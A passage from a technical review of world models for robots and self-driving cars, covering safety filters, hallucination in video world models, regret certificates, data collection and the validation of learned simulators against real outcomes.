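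In the hardware test, a real robot arm removed blocks from a Jenga tower. The training data contained 480 successful runs, 90 failures and 150 random runs without contact. Seo and colleagues then replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with LatentSafe and in 8% with UNISafe.

This is strong evidence that uncertainty helps in situations like these, although with four failures in 50, the true failure rate could be as high as 17% at 95% confidence. All the replayed sequences were known to end in failure, so the test could not measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a good player. The tower also had the same arrangement of blocks throughout.

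### When the networks agree on a wrong answer

Networks trained without data from wet floors may all make the same mistake about them. Cao and Bansal produced this kind of error by training a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then adding a slippery region that made the car travel 50% faster. UNISafe's uncertainty stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle, because the networks had all learned the same normal speed.

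Cao and Bansal use the model's actual errors instead. At each step, their filter compares the predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the new image. Recent errors set the radius of a region around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest value of V in that region. In the slippery area, the errors rose immediately, and the filter steered the car away in time.

In tests with delayed camera images on a real robot arm throwing a tomato into a bin, the paper's filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best of its three rivals. The filter can respond only after the model has made an error, so it can't prevent an accident caused by the first error.

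Its guarantee is also loose, and it covers only prediction errors, not accidents. With the settings Cao and Bansal used for a simulated arm, the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius is at most 30% plus 17/T for a run of T steps, with probability at least 95%. For 100 steps, the bound is 47%.

### What caution costs

Suppose the log from the loading dock contains no data within 5 m of the edge. UNISafe would treat the 5 m line as the edge, so a robot moving at 3 m/s would have to start braking 8 m from the actual edge. It could not load lorries there. The exploration policy therefore determines where the robot may work, whether or not the excluded area is dangerous.

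In the experiments, UNISafe overrode 38% of the Dreamer policy's actions, compared with 7% for LatentSafe, and left more of the tasks unfinished. A variant that did not separate missing data from randomness had slightly fewer failures, 18%, but overrode 51% of the actions and left 28% of the tasks unfinished. When Cao and Bansal ran UNISafe on an arm placing a globe on a shelf beside a vase, it kept classifying states as unfamiliar until the arm stalled. They rightly point out that an unfinished task is usually less serious than a broken vase, but operators have a reason to switch off a filter that often prevents useful work.

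A better threshold can't solve this problem. In the car test without failure data, raising the threshold by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states classified as safe from 5% to 56%. The engineer needs data from the places where the robot will work, including recoveries from near-failures.

### Bounding missed hazards

Conformal prediction can limit how often a filter misses hazards if the engineer has examples of hazards. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) trained a classifier to give dangerous actions high scores, then calibrated it on 598 recorded hazards. They set the filter to refuse any action that scored at or above the 11th-lowest score among those hazards. The filter then has at most a 2% chance of accepting a new hazard from the same source.

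A 2% bound requires at least 49 recorded hazards, and a 0.1% bound requires 999. If all 90 Jenga failures were reserved for calibration, the lowest possible bound would be about 1.1%, and none would be left for training.

The test used a simulated ball in a maze, with a block that appeared only in the camera images. The first filter used the world model's own latent state. It accepted 1.8% of all hazards, within the intended 2% bound, but 15% of those caused by the block. The encoder received images of the block but did not keep it in the latent state, because its training rewarded predicting the next latent state and did not specifically reward keeping obstacles. The overall rate stayed within the bound because most hazards involved walls. An engineer who cares about one kind of hazard therefore has to calibrate on that kind separately.

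Mootz and colleagues also trained a separate encoder on the safety labels alone. Its filter accepted 2.9% of the block hazards and refused 16% of safe actions, compared with 30% for the first filter. The ball reached 72% of goals, up from 39%. This is one simulated environment, but it shows that recording a hazard isn't enough if the encoder discards it. The bound covers only the random actions in the log, and extending it to actions a planner proposes is future work.

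### Testing the finished filter

Wang, Cohen and colleagues warn that learned safety certificates can be highly sensitive to how the engineer samples the training states. Their case studies compare methods, not sampling schemes, so the car experiment with added random trajectories is more direct evidence. But they show how the problem arises in one example, where they trained a certificate on simulated runs of a car whose backup controller followed the centre of a track. Good controllers of this kind, like adaptive controllers, produce data concentrated around their target, so the training method sampled the starting states of runs more often. The certificate never classified an unsafe state as safe, but its error rate for classifying safe states as unsafe was 37%, because it counted a state as safe only if that controller could handle it.

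To verify a learned filter statistically, a tester runs the system from a sample of starting states in the region classified as safe and counts the failures. If there are none, the calculation is the same as for the fifty descents of the ramp, and 299 runs are enough to show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of starts lead to failure. For a simulated racing car, Wang, Cohen and colleagues used a million runs of two seconds each. At the 1% level, the learned certificates covered between 21% and 51% of the drivable region.

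The 299 runs for a latent filter have to take place on the real robot or in an independent simulator, because runs inside the world model would only test the filter against the model that produced it. The result no longer applies if the environment changes. Methods that prove worst-case safety avoid sampling, but they need known dynamics or other strong assumptions and scale poorly to large systems.

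The choice of starting states matters here too. If 5% of starts are close to the boundary of the safe region and all the failures happen there, an overall failure rate of 1% means that one in five of those starts fails. The filter matters most near that boundary, so the tester should sample starts there as a separate batch and bound their failure rate separately.

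## Video world models used for planning

A video world model takes the latest camera frames and a proposed action and generates the next frame, whereas a latent safety filter works with compressed states and doesn't need to generate images. Feeding each new frame back in with another action produces a rollout that a person can watch. In a common design, a tokenizer converts frames into short codes and back. A dynamics model predicts each new code by starting from random noise and removing it in several steps, so the same action can produce different videos.

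A planner chooses actions by comparing rollouts. The planner in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) draws 32 candidate sequences of 32 actions each, generates two rollouts for each candidate and adds up the rewards that the model predicts. It then draws new candidates close to the best ones. After three rounds, it carries out the first 16 actions and starts again from the new image. The planner thus generates about 190 imagined rollouts for every 16 real steps. With so many to choose from, it may well pick one whose outcome the model wrongly predicts to be good, which is the weakness Ross and Bagnell described.

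A realistic video can still lead a planner to choose a poor action. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a simulated robot arm. One model's sharp video showed the tip of the arm reaching its target, but the arm missed when the action was carried out. Another model's video was blurred and contained ghost images of the arm, yet it led the planner to the best available action.

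### Three kinds of hallucination

Hansen and Wang call a rollout a hallucination if it looks plausible but departs from what would really happen. They argue that hallucinations come mainly from sparse training data, and that a larger or better-designed network is not the main remedy. To test this, they needed training data they controlled and environments where they could collect more, so they built MMBench2. It contains 65,600 trajectories (427 hours of video) from 210 simulated tasks, with every action and reward recorded. The tasks include moving objects with a robot arm, walking, navigating mazes and playing arcade games. The trajectories come from expert policies, expert policies with altered actions, random actions and people at a keyboard.

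They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and kept ten for later tests. It hallucinated in three ways:

- In a perceptual hallucination, the tokenizer gets the scene wrong before any time has passed. Given a new maze, it may put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data.
- In an action-marginalised hallucination, the model ignores the action and shows the future that usually follows.
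- In a scene-diverging hallucination, something impossible happens during the rollout, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

A world model that ignores actions is especially dangerous when used for planning. If nearly all recorded descents of a warehouse ramp are slow, the model may show a slow, safe descent even when the planner inputs full-speed actions. Hansen and Wang test for this by shuffling the actions among the examples in a batch. If the prediction error rises by less than 10%, they count the model as ignoring actions.

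### Predicting where a rollout will fail

Hansen and Wang propose three warning signals that require no labels or extra training. The tokenizer residual measures how much a predicted code changes when the tokenizer decodes it into an image and encodes it again. Flow instability measures how much the prediction still changes during the later steps of noise removal. Inter-seed variance measures how much predictions differ when they start from different noise. All three rise when a scene has a lot of movement, so Hansen and Wang divide each one by the scene's typical motion.

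On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.80 with the accuracy of the rollout. A randomly chosen task in which the model ignored actions had a higher signal than a randomly chosen task from the rest between 87% and 89% of the time, compared with 80% for scene motion alone. For tasks in which the rollout was less accurate than a frozen image, the corresponding figures were 92% to 94% for the signals and 93% for scene motion alone. The signals are therefore more useful for detecting ignored actions than for detecting this second failure.

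The number of frames recorded for a task was barely better than chance at predicting either failure. Hallucination could still be a coverage problem, since a thousand frames might cover a swinging pendulum but not an Atari game. Changing the data tests this better than correlations do. The 20 tasks with the most frames supplied 26% of the training data, and the 20 with the fewest supplied 0.7%. When Hansen and Wang trained the model further while sampling all tasks equally, rollouts became more accurate and the model responded more to actions.

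High inter-seed variance does not always mean that data are missing, because in a random environment even a perfect model would produce different futures from different noise. UNISafe's uncertainty measure corrects for this.

### Fifty trajectories per task

Hansen and Wang then asked which new data would best adapt the model to the ten unseen tasks. They collected 50 trajectories per task with each of five policies and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set. The curiosity policy generates candidate rollouts inside the model and executes the one with the highest tokenizer residual. In the table, rollout accuracy is in decibels relative to repeating the last frame, and the planning score runs from 0 to 1. Taking random actions without a planner scores 0.118.

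| New data | Rollout accuracy | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| No actions taken | 0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 2.7 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 3.9 | 0.362 |
| All five together | 4.0 | 0.390 |

Random data made the rollouts far more accurate but lowered the planning score from 0.276 to 0.228, probably because random actions seldom get near the goal, so the model learns little about the states that matter for planning. Another possible reason is that the planner starts its search from a policy that imitates the recorded actions. If fine-tuning also changes that policy, random data would give the search a worse starting point and expert data a better one. The planning scores cannot separate this effect from the quality of the world model.

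Each score averages only three episodes per task, or 30 in total. On ten tasks the model had already seen, data from all five sources together scored 0.308, below curiosity data alone (0.332) and even data in which the policy did nothing (0.316). Adding expert and human data seems unlikely to hurt this much, so differences of a few hundredths are probably noise. There is reasonable evidence that curiosity beats random actions on unseen tasks, but only weak evidence that it falls short of expert data. Curiosity's practical advantage is that it requires neither an expert policy nor a human player.

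### From a regret bound to a certificate

Kim and colleagues start from the decision. In their setting, the planner sees a scene x and chooses one action a from a fixed list, and that action determines the whole video. Let μ(x, a) be the true expected utility, for example how close a block ends up to its target, and let û(x, a) be the estimate from the model's videos. The regret is the utility of the best action minus the utility of the chosen one. If δ is the error μ − û, then

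regret = [û(best) − û(chosen)] + [δ(best) − δ(chosen)]

The model supplies the first bracket. The second depends on the model's errors for two particular actions, whereas the data show errors for whichever actions the old policy took. To convert one into the other, Kim and colleagues weight each recorded clip by α(x, a) = π(a | x) / π_b(a | x). This ratio compares how often a policy π and the old policy π_b take that action in that scene, like the coverage ratio before taking its maximum. The second bracket then equals the average, over the recorded clips, of δ times the difference between the two policies' weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average cannot exceed the product of their root-mean-square sizes. Averaged over scenes, this gives

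regret(π) ≤ ε × ‖α_π* − α_π‖ + E[û(x, a*) − û_π(x)]

where a* is the best action, π* always takes it, and û_π is the model's estimate for the planner's own choice. The double bars denote a root-mean-square over the data, and ε is the root-mean-square error. An error that is the same for every action in a scene cancels out of the second bracket, so Kim and colleagues remove it before they calculate ε.

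The engineer cannot calculate this bound because the best action is unknown. Kim and colleagues therefore replace π* with a policy that takes the same action b in every scene. Reversing the signs gives the certificate

Cert_b = E[û_π(x) − û(x, b)] − ε × ‖α_b − α_π‖

The first term is the planner's predicted advantage over always taking b. The second allows for model error and grows when the data contain few examples of the actions on which the two policies differ. The model passes if the result is above −τ for every action on the list, where τ is a chosen tolerance. The engineer estimates ε from validation clips and the weights from a model of the old policy.

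Suppose a robot can push a block from the left or the right. The planner always pushes from the right, the model predicts that this raises the chance of success by 0.5, and ε is 0.05. The result depends heavily on how often the old policy pushed from the right:

| Share of clips with a right push | Difference in weights | Allowance for error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.3 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
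| 5% | 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 0.5% | 14.2 | 0.71 | −0.21 |

If the old policy never pushed from the right, the weight would be infinite and no predicted advantage would be enough. If it did so 0.5% of the time, a thousand validation clips would contain only about five right pushes, so the estimate of ε would also be rough.

Kim and colleagues tested a version of the certificate for single scenes on Language-Table, a benchmark in which a robot arm pushes a block towards a target. They scaled regret so that the best action scores 0 and a random action averages 1. The 22% of decisions that passed the test had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Selecting decisions by pixel accuracy would have been counterproductive, because the 22% whose videos had the highest pixel accuracy had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest.

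Part of the gap between 0.06 and 0.38 reflects how much data each model had. The certificate passed 37% of decisions when the old policy had often varied its actions, which also makes planning easier, and 4% when it almost never had. The rank correlation between certificate and regret was −0.67 overall and −0.40 among the decisions of a single model, still much stronger than the near-zero correlation between pixel accuracy and regret within a model. The certificate also worked on CogVideoX-2B, a larger pretrained video model, where regret was 0.016 for decisions that passed and 0.245 for the others.

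### Where to collect new clips

The full method, called CURE, also uses the weights to decide what to record next. It sets a cap M on the weight that an action would have if a policy chose evenly from the list. With |B| actions on the list, staying under the cap requires each action to make up at least 1/(|B| × M) of the clips in similar scenes. The deficit is the number of clips missing:

d(x, b) = n × max{0, 1/(|B| × M) − π_b(b | x)}

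where n is the number of training clips. With 10,000 clips, ten actions and a cap of 20, each action needs a share of 0.5%, or 50 clips. An action with ten clips has a deficit of 40, and one that the old policy never took has a deficit of 50. If the model predicts that the planner beats an action with too few clips, the data cannot confirm that prediction. CURE then draws new scene-action pairs in proportion to their deficits, carries them out and retrains the model.

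The main test used an old policy that departed from its default action in only 0.5% of clips. Each rule for choosing data could add 300 clips:

| How the 300 clips were chosen | Regret |
|---|---|
| No new clips | 0.73 |
| Largest deficits (CURE) | 0.29 |
| Equal numbers of each action | 0.31 |
| Action the model ranks best | 0.34 |
| Where the model is most uncertain | 0.38 |
| More clips from the old policy | 0.38 |

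Recording every action equally often did almost as well as CURE. Kim and colleagues explain that nearly every action lacked data in this test, so there was little to gain from identifying the ones that lacked it. CURE's advantage was clearer when the budget had to cover several datasets with different amounts of support. CURE then needed 600 clips to reach a regret of 0.13, while an even split of the budget needed 900.

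The fall in regret from 0.73 to 0.29 probably overstates the benefit of choosing clips well. If the old policy behaved as before, 300 more clips from it would contain only one or two unusual actions, yet adding them still reduced regret to 0.38. Retraining or a wider range of scenes may account for some of that reduction. The difference between 0.38 and 0.29 is a better estimate of the collection rule's effect.

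Easier remedies worked only where the data already contained some examples. CURE can give rare clips more weight in training, using a method from *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (Kim, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The method's theory assumes that the old policy was likely enough to take every action of interest. When the old policy varied its actions in 5% of clips, reweighting reduced regret from 0.25 to 0.17. At 0.5%, reweighting made no difference on this task, and letting the planner compare 128 actions instead of 16 didn't help either.

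### What a passing certificate leaves open

The certificate compares the planner with fixed actions, which can be weak baselines. Suppose pushing left works only in half of the scenes and pushing right works only in the other half, so always choosing the same push succeeds in 50% of scenes. A planner that succeeds in 60% beats both fixed actions and could pass, although a perfect planner would succeed in every scene. The single-scene version is stricter because it compares the actions within each scene, but it skips actions with too little data, and one of those could be much better than the planner's choice.

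A planner with low regret can also cause serious harm. If every available push would knock a glass off the table, the best push has zero regret. If the utility measures only the distance from the block to its target, the planner may not account for the glass at all. Wang and colleagues' survey of world-model safety draws a related distinction between a model that keeps enough information for a task and one that keeps enough to choose safely.

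Removing errors common to all actions creates another problem for safety claims. A model that underestimates the chance of breaking the glass by ten percentage points for every push still ranks the pushes correctly. Its ε is zero, so it can pass, but it cannot support a claim that the glass will break in fewer than 1% of runs.

An engineer could adapt the derivation to bound harm directly. If h is the predicted chance of breaking the glass and ε_h is the full root-mean-square error in that prediction, the true chance is at most

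h + ε_h × ‖α_π‖

If a planner always uses a push recorded in 25% of clips, ‖α_π‖ is 2. If ε_h is 0.05, the bound is 10% even if the model predicts no breakages. To support a 1% limit, ε_h would have to be 0.005 or less.

Extending either calculation to long plans is harder. CURE certifies one action per video. If the old policy had a 25% chance of taking each of ten successive actions, it would produce the whole sequence about once in a million runs, and the weight for that sequence would be about a million.

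### Why the two studies give different advice

Hansen and Wang collect data where their model's signal is high. Kim and colleagues found that collecting where the model was most uncertain did no better than running the old policy for longer. They argue that uncertainty estimates are unreliable in exactly the places where data are missing. But the two studies asked different questions:

| | Hansen and Wang | Kim and colleagues |
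|---|---|---|
| Aim | Adapt to environments the model has never seen | Choose well from a list of actions |
| Length of a plan | 32 actions | One action for the whole video |
| Measure | Task score (higher is better) | Regret (lower is better) |
| Signal for new data | Tokenizer residual | Missing support |
| Simplest rival | Random actions | Equal numbers of each action |

With ten actions and one choice per video, an even split quickly covers every option. Choosing randomly at each of several hundred steps mostly makes a robot jitter near its starting point, so curiosity has much more room to improve on random choice than on an even split. Counting actions is also difficult in Hansen and Wang's tasks, where each action consists of up to 16 continuous numbers, so computing CURE's deficits would require some way to group similar actions.

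The signals also serve different purposes. Almost everything in a new environment is unfamiliar, so Hansen and Wang's signals have to lead the policy towards any of the many states missing from its data. CURE needs to rank the possible actions within one scene. Hansen and Wang's tests compare sequences from 200 tasks, so they do not show whether a signal can do this. If a model ignores an unusual action, it may predict the familiar outcome, which the tokenizer can reproduce perfectly. The residual would then be low even though that action needs data.

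Neither study tested the other's collection rule, so there is no direct evidence that either rule is better in general. Kim and colleagues' results also show that uncertainty can be useful for choosing actions. CURE's closest competitor ran ten world models and scored each action with a cautious estimate based on how much their predictions differed. With the same data, its average regret where support was lowest was 0.43, compared with 0.39 for CURE.

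When the possible actions fit on a short list and the old policy's usual actions are known, counting missing examples is the better choice because it takes few resources and doesn't depend on the model's ability to detect its own errors. For long sequences in a new environment, an uncertainty signal is more practical, preferably with some data chosen without it. Better signals may also help. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) trains a video model to estimate its confidence in each small part of a frame, which could distinguish uncertainty about the robot's gripper from uncertainty about the background. These estimates still need to be checked on actions missing from the training data.

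### WAKER and the choice of environments

Researchers were using uncertainty to direct data collection before the recent video models. In 2023, *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* introduced WAKER, an algorithm that chooses which environment to explore next. It addresses a case in which the engineer doesn't yet know the task. The regret on any later task is at most

4γ / (1 − γ)² × e

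where γ is the discount factor and e is the model's average error under a policy that seeks out its largest errors. If that policy can't find serious errors, no task should expose them. The bound is demanding, though. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 5% per step, it is uninformative unless e is below about 1.3%.

The true error is unknown, so WAKER uses disagreement among several networks as a proxy. It favours environments with high disagreement but picks one at random 20% of the time, which gives some protection when the networks agree on a wrong answer.

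In one simulated task, a robot had to sort blocks in rooms of different sizes. Over the worst ten of 100 rooms, policies trained with WAKER scored 0.71, compared with 0.40 for choosing rooms to explore at random and 0.24 for exploring only the most complex rooms. WAKER's results also depended on how the robot explored each room, and the score fell to 0.01 when it took random actions. Performance in the worst ten rooms is more relevant to safety than the overall average, but the score measures success at sorting, not harm.

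### Data that reveal what actions do

A third proposal is to collect data that show the effects of actions. Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, measure how much knowing the action helps to predict the next state. If an expert always takes the same action in a given state, this measure is zero there, because the action adds no information beyond the state. The data then don't show what other actions would do in that state, so the model can predict their effects only by extrapolating. In system identification, excitation fails in the same way when feedback alone determines the input.

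Bateman and colleagues' method, AIM, rewards a robot for transitions that make it easier to infer which action caused them, and for visiting states that the data lack. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, they added 500 episodes collected this way to about 3,000 expert demonstrations. The resulting model predicted the position of the robot's tip as well as a model trained on 300,000 expert episodes. A standard curiosity method made these predictions slightly worse. They suggest that curiosity creates isolated clusters of data far from the demonstrations, while AIM expands outwards from them.

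The advantage was less clear for the block. In a test where the robot pushed the block away from its target, the AIM model placed 20% of the block's pixels correctly over 33 steps, compared with 24% for the curiosity model and 28% for the model trained on the 300,000 expert episodes. Predicting what a robot might knock over requires accurate predictions for the objects as well as for the robot. The study did not test planning or Hansen and Wang's signals.

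Uncertainty signals also have practical drawbacks on real robots. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes the ideal collection policy as one that reduces the model's uncertainty as much as possible, but it uses the simpler method of giving a general-purpose robot policy many different instructions to encourage varied behaviour. The paper explains that a live uncertainty signal would require frequent updates to a large video model, could be unstable, and might drift in ways that complicate monitoring and safety.

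Even the choice of policy checkpoint affects the variety of the data. *Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) found that as training on demonstrations continues, a robot policy can become more reliable on average while losing its rare successes in difficult situations. The paper tested how this affects world models, using a real robot that pushed a T-shaped block. Two world models were each trained on the demonstrations plus 200 rollouts, which came from the policy saved at epoch 46 for one model and from the final policy, at epoch 200, for the other.

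On new rollouts, training on the earlier policy's data gave an accuracy of 27.9 decibels for the first four predicted frames, compared with 26.8 for the later policy's data. For the next four frames, the figures were 25.2 and 24.1. Both gaps correspond to roughly a fifth less squared pixel error from the same number of rollouts. The earlier policy also succeeded more often in this test, so the extra variety did not come with worse performance. It is unknown whether the extra variety would improve planning.

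### Rollouts beyond the knowledge boundary

Uncertainty can also determine which imagined rollouts a policy learns from. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, by Liu, Peng and colleagues, defines a model's knowledge boundary as the edge of the region where its predictions are reliable, and estimates it from the disagreement among five small networks. The agent earns an extra reward for exploring where the networks disagree. While it trains inside the model, a filter discards a rollout if at least a quarter of its steps have unusually high disagreement compared with steps at the same position in other recent rollouts. The filter would therefore not detect a problem if all recent rollouts became unreliable together.

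In a simulated highway test, the agent drove 502 metres on average, compared with 391 for DreamerV3, the method it builds on. Its crash intensity was also higher, at 3,064 compared with 2,449. Crash intensity per metre was almost the same, at about 6.1 and 6.3, so the agent drove farther but was not clearly safer. This agent seeks out high disagreement, whereas UNISafe avoids it. To limit crashes during exploration, an engineer would need a separate constraint, such as the cost budget in ActSafe.

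## Driving and robot simulators learned from recorded data

Engineers also use video world models to test finished policies. The policy receives a generated camera frame and chooses an action, and the model generates the frames that follow. This repeats until a person or a vision-language model judges whether the run succeeded. Developers of robots and self-driving cars increasingly treat the results as evidence of how a policy would perform in the real world.

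Learned simulators are attractive mainly because real tests take so much human time. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 100 hours of human work for 2,500 real test runs of OpenVLA, a general-purpose robot policy. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% requires 3,000 runs without a failure, which would take 120 hours at that rate, and each new version of the policy would need its own 3,000 runs. *WorldEval* (2025) points out that real tests can also be dangerous, because a new learning method may produce a policy that hurts its operators or damages the robot.

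### Recordings of people who rarely fail

Most training data come from human drivers and people operating robots by remote control. Few drivers steer toward a wall, and most recorded grasps succeed. Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) found in *ReSim* that driving models trained only on such data tend to predict safe outcomes whatever the car does. An earlier model, Vista, did not follow their command to steer off the road.

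If a policy steers toward a crash barrier, a model trained on careful drivers may show the car drifting back into its lane. The simulated crash rate would then be zero, however often the policy crashes in reality.

The problem is worse if the policy learned from the same recordings as the simulator, because neither was trained on data showing what happens after an unusual mistake. According to Wang and colleagues' survey, the value of a simulated test therefore depends on how independent the simulator is from the policy and how well the test covers the conditions of use.

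### The action-coverage gap

*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as off-policy evaluation, which means estimating one policy's performance from data gathered by another. When the policy under test takes actions that the recorded drivers rarely or never took, the simulator has to extrapolate, a problem the paper calls the action-coverage gap.

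The cautious script on the warehouse ramp left the same kind of gap in the data, but the engineer could see it because an interval model assigns a range from 0 to 1 to an action that never occurred. A video model can produce an equally sharp video with a million examples or with none.

Engineers build conventional simulators from equations and can check each part against physics or measurements. They can check a generative simulator by replaying recorded actions inside it and comparing the result with the recording. Its error is unmeasurable only for actions that nobody has carried out, although those include many of the most dangerous ones. Oefinger and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they argue that the error is immeasurable because the simulator generates futures that nobody has recorded.

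Their proposed standard has five levels, and a simulator has to satisfy each one before it can reach the next:

| Level | What the developer may claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | Nothing about the policy | Realistic, stable video |
| L1, action-robust | The simulated world responds to actions | Different commands produce correspondingly different videos |
| L2, envelope-declared | Results are valid within declared conditions and up to a declared length of run | Those limits, checks against real behaviour, and a detector that refuses unfamiliar inputs |
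| L3, failure-attributable | The developer can tell the simulator's failures from the policy's | Known signs of failure outside the limits, and a procedure for assigning each failure to its source |
| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Within the limits, good results in simulation predict good results in reality | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes |

A simulated result would count as safety evidence only at L4. Oefinger and colleagues concede that no general method yet exists for L2, and that L3 needs data on real failures, which are scarce. They offer the levels as an initial proposal, and it is still unclear whether these are sufficient or in the right order.

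### The better-looking model steered worse

The paper's appendix applies the lower levels to two open driving models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). Each model generated 400 videos, 50 for each of eight commanded manoeuvres, such as curving left or stopping. A separate network then estimated the car's manoeuvre and path from each video.

| Measurement | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Visual distance from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
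| The same, with more weight on motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Videos ending within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| Longest run with an average error within 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

A developer who relied on the visual scores would choose Vista, which showed the wrong manoeuvre two-thirds of the time. Both models still pass L1, which requires only that a model follow commands clearly more often than chance (12.5% here).

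The 1.8 m limit in the last row is half the width of a lane. The car in the braking test takes 1.9 seconds to stop from 10 m/s and 3.3 seconds from 20 m/s. Vista's time limit is therefore too short for either stop, and Epona's is slightly too short for the stop from 20 m/s. These time limits are based on averages, so some individual videos leave the lane sooner. Both models also did poorly on commands to start or stop.

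The comparison covers only two models, which differ in design, size and training data. The network that estimated the paths was off by an average of 0.77 m on real video. The commands were ordinary manoeuvres, and the measurements compared each video with its command, not with what a real car would have done. The results are good evidence that visual quality can be a misleading guide to how well a model follows actions, but they don't show how either model handles a crash.

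Ma and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They took 324,000 generated segments from entries by more than 100 teams in a public competition, chained them into complete runs, and had people compare these with the real runs. Across the entries, measures of visual fidelity correlated with the human scores at 0.78 on average.

Part of that correlation comes from the scoring. A run earned two points for showing the right outcome and one for looking right, so visual quality was part of the target. Poor entries can also be bad at everything, which raises the correlation, while Vista and Epona are both competent. Visual quality is therefore useful for rejecting a broken simulator but less useful for choosing between two good ones. Oefinger and colleagues use it this way at L0, as a minimum requirement rather than a ranking. Some visual measures were misleading in Ma and colleagues' data.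 Two measures of picture stability had correlations of −0.45 and −0.42, because a video in which nothing moves scores well on both.

### Missed grasps shown as successes

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares generated videos with real recordings of the same actions. People operated two kinds of robot or used their own hands in 275 of the benchmark's 335 episodes, and a learned policy controlled a robot in the other 60. The tasks are picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. The human-operated episodes last about two minutes and contain several attempts each, and about 40% of the attempts fail.

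A model receives the first frame and the recorded actions, then generates the whole episode. At the end of each attempt, a vision-language model checks the generated frame against a description of what really happened, for example that the gripper is holding the fruit. In one case, the real gripper missed the fruit but the generated video showed a successful grasp.

Duan and colleagues tested seven models, five of them on AgiBot's G2 robot. In that robot's human-operated episodes, scores for correct physical outcomes ranged from 51 to 73 out of 100 over the first 30 seconds and from 33 to 60 over full episodes. If each attempt had a single yes-or-no outcome, a model that always showed success would score about 60. The benchmark's criteria are more varied, but the comparison suggests that a score of 60 would mean little in a safety test.

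The score also counts both real successes that the model shows as failures and real failures that it shows as successes. The first kind of error wastes time by making the policy look worse than it is. The second can get a dangerous policy approved, so a safety test needs a separate rate for it.

All seven models tracked the arm or hand better than the object it was handling. On a 100-point scale of how closely the generated positions matched the real ones, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the robot's arm and 45.4 for the object, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. The commands largely determine where the arm goes, but the object's motion depends on whether and how the gripper touches it. In one generated video, the arm closely followed its real path, but the drawer stayed open when the real one had closed.

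A simulator could therefore pass L1 and still get the outcome wrong. Similarly, a driving model could move the car as commanded but get other drivers' reactions wrong. The path measurements for Vista and Epona would not detect this error.

### Adding bad driving from a conventional simulator

For ReSim, Yang and colleagues generated the missing actions in CARLA, a conventional driving simulator, where crashes do no damage. They used two driving policies, a competent one and one that sampled steering and speed at random from preset values. They added 88,000 simulated clips, each about five seconds long, to 85,000 clips of human driving with recorded actions and four million without.

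Adding the CARLA data reduced the gap between the commanded path and the generated one from 1.18 to 0.86 on Waymo recordings the model had never seen. Real video scores 0.58 on this measure because the path estimates are imperfect, so the extra data removed about half of the avoidable error.

In another test, ReSim chose between two driving policies' plans in 300 difficult scenes where one policy failed and the other succeeded. The chosen plans scored 74.1 with the CARLA data and 69.7 without it. Averaging the two policies' plans scored 66.8, and always picking the better plan would have scored 94.2. The CARLA data improved ReSim's choices, but they were still far from reliable.

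These comparisons removed all the CARLA clips at once, including the competent driving, so they cannot show how much of the gain came from the random driver. The Waymo test also used only paths that human drivers had taken. For dangerous actions, people compared videos from several models and preferred ReSim's for both realism and following the command, but their judgments of plausibility are weaker evidence than a comparison with real crashes. The model learns its crashes from CARLA, so any errors in CARLA's collision physics may carry over.

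Adding more ordinary video is easier but a poor substitute. Ma and colleagues added general videos of physical events to a set of robot demonstrations, which raised the average of seven quality measures. The entire gain came from one of the two stability measures that had been misleading in their analysis. The average of the other six fell slightly, from 0.619 to 0.612, and the arm did not follow its real path any more accurately.

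### Failing on purpose

A real robot arm can often fail safely, since a missed grasp usually breaks nothing. To train models for their benchmark, Duan and colleagues recorded 1,779 one-minute episodes on the G2 robot, in which about 20% of the attempts failed or were clumsy. They wanted models to learn what a wrong action does instead of linking every action to success. All five models tested on that robot trained on these data, so the benchmark scores don't measure how much the failures helped. The closest measured effect is from Seo and colleagues' simulated car, where a few random trajectories made a safety filter much more accurate.

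An engineer can also hold back some deliberate failures from training and use them to measure how often the simulator misses a failure. Suppose the engineer replays 300 of these failures and the simulator reproduces 180 as failures. Its detection rate is then about 60%, and at least 55% with 95% confidence. If a new policy fails in 6% of simulated runs, its real failure rate is at most about 6% / 0.55, or 11%. With only 30 deliberate failures and the same 60% detection rate, the limit would be about 14%. Successes that the simulator wrongly shows as failures can only make this limit more conservative.

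This correction holds only if the new policy fails in ways that resemble the deliberate failures. If the operators only dropped fruit and the policy also knocks over glasses, the 60% may not apply. The engineer should record some supervised runs of the new policy and compare its failures with the deliberate ones.

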